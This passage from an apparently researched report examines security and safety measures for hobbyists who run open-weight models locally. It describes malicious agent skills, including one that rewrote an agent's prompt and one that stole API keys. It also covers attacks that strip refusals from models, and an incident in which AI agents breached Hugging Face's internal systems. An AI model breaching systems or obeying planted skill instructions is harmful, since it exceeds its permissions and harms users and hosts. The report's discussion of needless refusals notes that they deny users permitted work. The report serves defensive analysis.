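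| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 on several sites | 157 (0.16%) | Harmful behaviour confirmed |

The range from 0.16% to 12% reflects different marketplaces and standards of proof. A few accounts also uploaded skills in bulk, and one uploaded 677 of the 1,184 in Antiy's count. The malicious share of the skills people installed may therefore differ from 12%. It could even be higher, because the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above legitimate ones.

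*SKILLLITE* also cites a Cisco report that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That would imply a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, far fewer than Bitdefender examined. The 20% figure may combine a later count of malicious skills with an earlier count of all skills.

After the campaign, OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. This helps when a skill contains known malware, but many malicious skills only tell the user or agent to download it from elsewhere. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) required a fake extra program. A few instead tried to change the agent, including one that rewrote the agent's prompt.

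Specialised scanners miss a lot too. *MalSkillBench* tested several scanners on a mix of the real skills and artificial examples. One from the security company Snyk caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills, although 93.2% of its warnings were correct. A warning from that scanner is a good reason to reject a skill, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that the skill is safe.

The attacks continued after February. *SKILLLITE* mentions a separate incident, summarised by the European Union's cybersecurity team in June, in which a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. The fake prerequisites suggest that refusing any skill that asks for a program from an unfamiliar address would stop many of these attacks. Members of the OpenClaw forums often recommend checking add-ons, but nobody seems to know how many users do.

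### Which signs of trust work?

Download counts are easy to fake. In May 2026 an account copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and told visitors to run an extra file. On Windows, that file installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). All but ten of the likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated.

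Hugging Face removed a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and contained a malicious file after HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same file. Their names imitated models that hobbyists might want, including GGUF versions and an uncensored Gemma model. A visitor could have avoided the malware by checking whether OpenAI's own account had published the Privacy Filter repository, or by refusing to run the extra file.

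A known uploader is a better sign, because someone who has shared thousands of working files has a reputation to lose. When Hodgkinson found an unusual template setting in some converted models, an innocent explanation was more likely because the models came from a well-known group that converts them on a large scale. Hodgkinson also read the setting, and its contents were harmless. A good record doesn't protect users if someone steals the uploader's account, and one stolen account could affect a lot of people because a few redistributors make so many of the copies.

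A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If a download's checksum matches the one the uploader published, the file almost certainly arrived unchanged. A match does not show that the uploader was honest, because an uploader can also publish a matching checksum for a malicious file. The malware in the fake Privacy Filter was in a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum.

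Scans by hosting sites catch some attacks but produce many false alarms. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result in Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers judged all 21 files labelled unsafe to be harmless. In a test on 706 harmless files, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177, or 25.1%.

Investigating a warning may take a lot of work. The scan flagged a popular language-analysis model with more than a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the file's operations and the source code of its library before clearing it. Few hobbyists would do that for every model. Frequent false alarms could also lead people to ignore the label, though neither team tested this.

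Users can warn each other in comments about problems that scanners miss. For example, a report on OpenClaw's GitHub page exposed the fake Yahoo Finance skill. But a warning only helps people who arrive after somebody has noticed the problem. Uploaders may also try to silence critics, as the accusers in the Reaper dispute say one publisher did.

### What if the host itself is compromised?

Most of these checks depend on Hugging Face. An attacker who controlled the site could replace both a model and its published checksum, and perhaps suppress the scan warning too. This danger became less theoretical in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

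The agents got in through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It exploited a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset and a template in the dataset's settings. Hobbyists face much the same dangers when they open a stranger's files. The agents reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face later published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account of how they moved through its systems.

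Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and verified that its published software packages were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruders lacked the access to publish one. Still, there is no sign that a hobbyist received an altered model because of the attack.

The company advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs use an account, but did not tell them to check models they had already downloaded. In the comments still visible under the announcement, readers mostly discussed how to use AI for defence and what hardware they would need. One asked for a way to receive future security notices, but nobody asked how to verify a downloaded model.

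Hobbyists have some protection because they keep their own copies. An attack on the website cannot change a file already on a home computer, and the hobbyist can compare that file with a later download. An independent list of checksums on another site would also help new users, if someone made it before the attack.

### What sharers can give away

People who share an agent's settings can also give away their API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service on its owner's account. *ASTELD* describes a weather skill that stole such keys from a file in OpenClaw's settings folder. A user who published that folder to help others copy a set-up would reveal the same keys.

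A stranger could then use the service at the owner's expense until the owner cancelled the key. Deleting the file may not be enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions and other people may already have copied it. Character cards, memory files and example conversations can also reveal private information, especially if the owner wrote them for a companion and never expected to share them.

It is unclear how often hobbyists make this mistake. The studies of ClawHub count what attackers put into shared files and don't measure what honest users leave in them by accident.

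A leaked Hugging Face token can also harm people other than its owner. If the token allows uploads, a thief could use it to replace the owner's models with malicious versions under a name that other hobbyists already trust.

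## Which safety measures from developers would hobbyists adopt?

Hobbyists would probably keep a safety measure switched on if it runs on their own machine, they can read and reverse it, and it causes them little inconvenience. Most measures like that protect the user. To protect other people from a misused model, a measure usually has to be hard to undo, but many hobbyists run models at home because they want to be able to change them.

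Four questions make the comparison more exact:

- Does the measure work without an internet connection?
- Can the user inspect it and reverse it?
- Does it make the model slower or less capable?
- Does it reduce a harm that evidence shows to be real?

The questions about control and cost are based on the motives that Lee and colleagues found on r/LocalLLaMA. Most of these measures are still proposals, so the answers are only predictions of what hobbyists would do.

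| Measure | Offline? | User can inspect and undo it? | Cost to the user | Evidence on harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | Yes | No, by design | Often a weaker model | Attackers overcome it in tests | Mostly research models |
| Filtering the training data | Yes | No | Small in tests | Works for some scientific knowledge | Some developers report doing it |
| Fewer needless refusals | Yes | Yes | None | Effect on demand unclear | Proposal |
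| Restricted agent permissions | Yes | Yes | Some interruptions | Many reports of lost files | Varies by program |
| Visible chat templates | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Attack works in tests, few real cases | Proposal |
| Warning before a server opens | Yes | Yes | One click | Thousands of open servers | Proposal |
| Local guard model | Yes | Yes | Memory and speed | Tests on text, not on users | Download counts |
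| Usage summaries and crisis information | Yes | Yes | Some annoyance | Plausible | Proposal |
| Exportable memories | Yes | Yes | None | Users grieve when a companion changes | Local files already allow it |
| Records of alterations | Yes, if the file carries them | Yes | None | Indirect | Partly in place |

### Training that resists tampering

Refusals are the only safeguard that hobbyists get when they download a model, so researchers have tried to make them harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested how well 21 open-weight models withstood nine kinds of attack. The researchers tried 40 versions of each attack on each model and kept the version that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth.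 They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the model answers dangerous requests in specific and convincing detail.

Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

The university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the experiment sound broader than it was. All 21 models had about eight billion parameters or fewer, and five were experimental versions of the same Llama model. Others were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants and which rarely refuse requests to begin with. But eight billion parameters is a typical size for a model on a home computer, and shorter tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

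The five experimental Llama models had all received extra training to resist attacks. One method, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, calls TAR promising but still at an early stage. Few hobbyists would choose a model that had lost more than half its score when they could download an undamaged one for free.

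Developers' own tests can also make a defence look better than it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that research on new defences often reports resistance to hostile training on thousands of examples, but that the best result when other teams test them is resistance to several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effect of these safeguards as a key evidence gap.

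Tamper resistance might appeal more to hobbyists as protection against accidents. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Someone who trains a model on family recipes and then lets their children use it has a reason to want it to keep refusing. After harmless training, the ordinary Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL. Both figures come from the most damaging settings the researchers could find, so a typical hobbyist's model would probably score lower.

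Another defence, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and only 2% of its training examples were harmful. It did almost nothing against a full attack. Developers could reasonably offer such a defence to people who want to keep a model's refusals, as long as they don't present it as a barrier to people who want to remove them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

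Developers can remove dangerous information from the training data so that a model never learns it and cannot give it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons filtered out. They first searched for documents with at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". More than 90% of the collection did not match and was kept. A small model then read the rest and decided what to remove, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

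The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but did as well as the other models on unrelated subjects. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which anyone can rent. They think finding suitable text would be harder, because the public collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That collection contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information, and actual dangerous information might be harder to assemble.

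Filtering has limits that matter at home:

- The filtered models could still answer when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A home user can do the same by connecting a model to a web search, although that person could also read the passage without a model.
- Filtering works on knowledge, and it does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or from trying to help with a harmful request.
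- Some knowledge is equally useful for attack and defence. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities such as offensive hacking, which are closely tied to defensive security work.
- The details matter. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one kind of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

Filtering out whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that models learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so they removed individual tokens instead.

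In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

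| Model with about one billion parameters | Medical text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Filtered by document | 0.10 million tokens |
| Unlearning added after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtered by token | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtered by document, with suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made recovery about 20 times harder than filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model was trained on. The suppressed model also became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

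Hobbyists can't easily reverse the filtering of training data, so it fails the test of control. They may not mind, because most would never notice it. An uncensored version of a filtered model should write a horror story as readily as any other uncensored model, but know less about pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues did not test abliteration, but that technique removes refusals without adding knowledge. Filtering doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, so it is the most promising measure for protecting other people from uncensored models.

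Hobbyists would have better grounds to object if a developer filtered too widely. Someone who runs a local model to read private medical letters would not want one that lacked medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mention filtering but don't say precisely what they removed. If developers published a description of the excluded subjects, people could check whether a model suits them before downloading it.

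The benefit of filtering also depends on the model's size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, and found that the larger models gained more dangerous ability. Filtering therefore matters most in the largest models, which few hobbyists can run.

### Would fewer needless refusals reduce demand for uncensored models?

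Some people may look for an uncensored model only because an ordinary one refused something harmless. If so, a developer that corrected needless refusals would lose fewer users to models with almost no safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that hobbyists want models that refuse fewer harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA asked for looser content filters and support for more languages when a thread invited requests for a future version of Google's Gemma. Members also used uncensored models to write horror stories, which an ordinary model could write without endangering anyone. The many uncensored models for coding, medicine and security also suggest a demand for fewer refusals.

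Needless refusals can't explain all the demand for uncensored models. About 30% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found advertise sexual role-play. Developers could allow that too, but many would see it as a change of policy rather than the correction of a mistake. People who object on principle to a company setting limits would still want an uncensored model even if the ordinary one never refused them anything reasonable. Heretic has also made abliteration so easy that some makers may apply it to every new release, however rarely the original model refuses.

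A researcher could start by comparing models of similar size and ability, released around the same time, that differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. If the argument is right, the models with fewer needless refusals should have fewer downloads of uncensored versions per download of the original. The difference should be large among versions for coding, medicine and security, and small among versions for sexual role-play.

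The comparison would need care because Mistral-7B-Instruct seems to refuse little of any kind. It had a harmfulness score of 0.64 in Hossain and colleagues' tests before any attack. Weak demand for an uncensored version of it would not show that people left other models because of *needless* refusals.

An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could make two versions of a model that refuse the same dangerous requests but differ in how often they refuse harmless ones. Each volunteer would receive one version at random, and a few months later researchers would ask the volunteers whether they had installed an uncensored model.

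Hobbyists would welcome fewer mistaken refusals, whatever else resulted, because the model would be more useful to them. Reducing these refusals without weakening the sensible ones is technically difficult for developers, because the internal direction that produces sensible refusals also produces many of the mistaken ones.

### Safer defaults in engines and agents

Restricting permissions is the best-justified safety measure for agents. Lost files and unauthorised messages are documented harms, and owners can widen an agent's access at any time. Constant approval requests are a poor way to restrict an agent because people soon approve almost everything. An agent that starts with access to one folder and no outgoing connections would interrupt its owner only when a job needed more access.

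Some owners would remove the default restrictions on the first day, as users of commercial coding tools often do. The restrictions would still help people who never open the settings, unless they follow instructions that bypass them. One Hugging Face page for a quantised copy of *gpt-oss-20b* gives a ready-made command for connecting the model to OpenClaw, with the options "--accept-risk" and "--skip-health". The names suggest that the command accepts a warning on the owner's behalf and skips a check, so somebody who pastes it may never learn what they agreed to.

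An engine could compare a model's chat template with the one in the developer's own release and show a one-line warning if they differ. This would be more useful than displaying the template, which few people would read. The check would take no effort from the user and would work offline once the engine has a copy of the original. The benefit would probably be small, because researchers have found few malicious templates in circulation and most of the warnings would concern harmless repairs. The engine could reduce these false alarms by recognising common repairs.

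A warning before a server opens to other computers would address a more common problem. The engine can detect when its owner changes the address from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0, and could then show the owner who will be able to connect. That is better than relying on owners to notice later that strangers have connected. Warning owners who use containers is harder, because a program inside a container usually can't detect which addresses the container software has opened to the outside.

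Sites that host models can also undermine such a warning. The Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* includes a command that starts Unsloth Studio, a program for running models, on 0.0.0.0. The next instruction is to open it at the computer's own address, which would work without the 0.0.0.0 setting.

The same lines appear on Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* page, which belongs to a different account, so Hugging Face probably generates them automatically. If it does, one correction would fix the instructions on many pages, and nobody would lose a feature they were using.

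### Guard models

A guard model reads prompts or replies and reports whether they break a policy. Hosted chatbots use similar filters, but a hobbyist can run a guard model at home. The best-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released on 29 October 2025 (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The user writes the policy in ordinary language, so a parent could ask the model to flag sexual content and ignore swearing.

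Casper and colleagues regard filters outside the model as weak protection for open-weight releases because users can trivially disable them. Hobbyists can accept these filters for the same reason. A filter won't stop somebody determined to misuse a model, but it can help a person who wants one for their children, for visitors or for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

Unlike most of these measures, guard models have download figures. In April 2026, LM Studio listed about 5,000 downloads for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and 1.5 million for the ordinary *gpt-oss* model of the same size, a ratio of about one to 300. On Ollama the ratio was about one to 45, with 132,000 downloads for *gpt-oss-safeguard* in April and six million for *gpt-oss* in May. The ordinary models had been out for almost three months longer, which explains only a little of the difference.

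There is still interest in the guard models. LM Studio's count for the guard had risen to 8,200 by August. A June copy of the smaller model's Hugging Face page lists 59,013 downloads in a month, and an August copy of the larger model's page lists 5,595.

None of these counts measures how many hobbyists filter their own conversations. Some downloads come from organisations that moderate other people's writing. In *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, for example, engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, describe testing the smaller guard as a way to reduce volunteer moderators' work. ROOST, a group that develops open safety tools, ran a hackathon for professional moderators. It acknowledges in *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* that even good guard models don't suit every context.

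Memory is an obstacle for hobbyists. LM Studio lists 12 gigabytes as the minimum for the smaller guard, more than twice the size of a quantised Llama 3.1 8B. A hobbyist with a 16-gigabyte graphics card would have to give the guard most of the card's memory. The guard also generates reasoning before each verdict, which delays every message it checks. A much smaller classifier for one or two purposes, such as spotting instructions hidden in an email, would suit more home computers, even if it followed complicated policies less well.

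### Optional features in companion front ends

General guard models miss much of the harm that companion chatbots can do. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user and another play a companion in 1,300 situations. They told the "user" model to push the companion towards a particular harm, such as encouraging self-harm or manipulating the user. Across ten companion models, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that some hobbyists can run, it reached 57.9%.

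The researchers then trained a guard on the failures. It scored 68.3 on a 100-point scale that balances missed harms against false alarms and weights every category equally, while OpenAI's smaller guard scored about 37. The new guard was trained on this kind of artificial conversation, so its lead might shrink with real users.

Liao and colleagues' categories also include infidelity and control, but a writer may want an unfaithful or controlling character. A front end such as SillyTavern can't easily distinguish a villain from a companion that is manipulating its user, so it would have to let users turn the guard on or off for each character.

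One simpler feature is a usage summary, which could show how many hours someone spent with each persona that week without analyzing the conversations. This would help people notice a change, especially those who talk to a persona late at night and lose track of time. It might not help someone who already knows how much time they spend and feels unable to cut back.

Privacy is the main objection to summaries. They create a record of intimate behaviour on a computer that a partner or parent may also use, and a detailed log would be a greater privacy risk than the conversations it describes if it were easier to find. A front end could limit the risk by keeping only weekly totals, storing them only on the user's own disk, and deleting them on request.

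A front end can store crisis line numbers for several countries and show them offline, though the numbers need occasional updates. If certain words trigger a message with these numbers, it will interrupt people who are writing a tragedy. r/LocalLLaMA members already complain that commercial filters are paternalistic, and many would soon turn the feature off. A permanent menu entry would not interrupt anyone, but a person in crisis might not think to open it.

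The front end could ask once, during installation, whether the user wants either feature. This respects people who say no and reaches those who would never have searched the settings. It also lets people decide while they are well. They could still change the setting later, since a local program can't stop a user who has administrator rights.

Exportable memories would be the easiest feature to persuade hobbyists to adopt. Companion users already move memories by hand, and local personas consist mostly of files, so front-end makers mainly need to use a format that other programs can read. Exporting memories would reduce the distress of losing a companion when a program stops working, but it could make a harmful attachment easier to continue. The files would also need protection because they may contain the most private things a person has written.

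The studies of companion users described earlier don't show whether these features work, because they measured moods and attachment without testing the features. SillyTavern's developers could test a usage summary fairly easily by recruiting volunteers, switching the summary on for a random half, and comparing the two groups' usage time, mood and contact with other people after a few months. If the summary made no difference, there would be little reason to ask other users to put up with it.

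### Records of how a model was altered

People who download a compressed copy of a model may not know that someone earlier removed its refusals. A machine-readable record could list the model a file came from, what each person or group changed, and whether the changes were meant to reduce refusals. Redistributors' software could then copy the record into every new file. GGUF files already store settings, so they could hold the record too, and it would be available offline.

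Hugging Face has part of this system. It uses fields in model cards to draw a family tree for each model. For example, the card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists gpt-oss-20b as the base model and "finetune" as the relation.

The tree can lose a step when people copy models. Another account has uploaded a copy of the guard model whose page still lists gpt-oss-20b as the base, probably because the uploader kept OpenAI's card unchanged. The copy therefore appears as a separate descendant of gpt-oss-20b rather than a copy of the guard model. This does little harm here, but with an uncensored model the same mistake would hide the change that a user most needs to know about.

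Most original uncensored models already carry a label naming the tool that made them. Their makers also have a reason to cooperate, because they care about credit and a permanent record would make copying easier to detect.

False records are the main risk. A dishonest maker could leave out a step, and users might then trust the file more than one with no record. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which a host could use to check popular models. These methods can show whether two models are related, but not what a maker intended. A host would also have to run test requests to learn whether the model still refuses harmful ones.

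A host's rules could lead makers to fill in the records less honestly, as the reworded GLM-5.3 description suggests. If Hugging Face removed every model whose record listed such changes, makers would learn to leave the field blank. The host would get better information if it promised never to remove a model solely because of what its maker accurately recorded. That promise would be hard to keep under political pressure, and the records would also help people find uncensored models.

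*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may make them less safe. It also points out that tracking a model's origin cannot prevent misuse. Records of origin would mainly help people who want to know what they are running and researchers who want to count altered models without guessing from their names.

Hugging Face would not need to persuade every uploader, because three accounts make about half of the compressed uncensored copies, and a few accounts also supply a large share of the downloads of ordinary models. According to figures posted on Hugging Face soon after gpt-oss launched, its five most downloaded versions had about 3.9 million downloads in total. About 1.5 million of those were of versions redistributed by LM Studio's community account and Unsloth. If a few such accounts set their conversion software to add records, most new copies would have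 them within months.

Whether redistributors agreed would depend on what the host asked them to do. Passing along a record with a model takes them almost no work and takes nothing away from users. But if they stopped copying uncensored models, many people would lose their reason for visiting these accounts, and others could fill the requests instead or move the files to sites that do less scanning.

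### Could safety settings arrive on release day?

Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make new models work with popular community tools from the day of release. They also want official benchmarks for quantised versions and suggest that hosts show which programs a model supports. Volunteers currently do much of this work after each release, and would rather spend the time building something new.

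The recommendation concerns convenience, but developers could include safety settings in the same package. A developer could publish its own GGUF file with a tested chat template, which would give engines an original to compare with later copies. It could add a short list of the permissions an agent needs for common jobs and a sample policy for a guard model. Redistributors would then have these files when they started making copies. If the settings came out a month later, people who had already downloaded the model and saw no reason to replace it would not get them.

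Some safety measures are already available to hobbyists. Ollama offered OpenAI's guard models on the day they came out. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for the same models. They are plain text, so a parent can read them, delete any rule they find silly and share the result with a friend, much as people share character cards.

Attackers could also exploit shared settings. A stranger could share a file that gives an agent access to the whole disk and claim that the agent needs it. Tool makers could prevent this by letting downloaded files tighten an agent's permissions but never loosen them, so that only the owner could grant more access.

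Hobbyists would be more likely to use safety settings that came with something they already wanted. Safetensors spread because it was the default and loaded faster, and most people didn't have to care about security to benefit from it. A developer's template could have a similar advantage if it made an agent's tool calls work on the first try. A guard model offers only safety and needs a separate download, which may partly explain why guard models are downloaded so much less.
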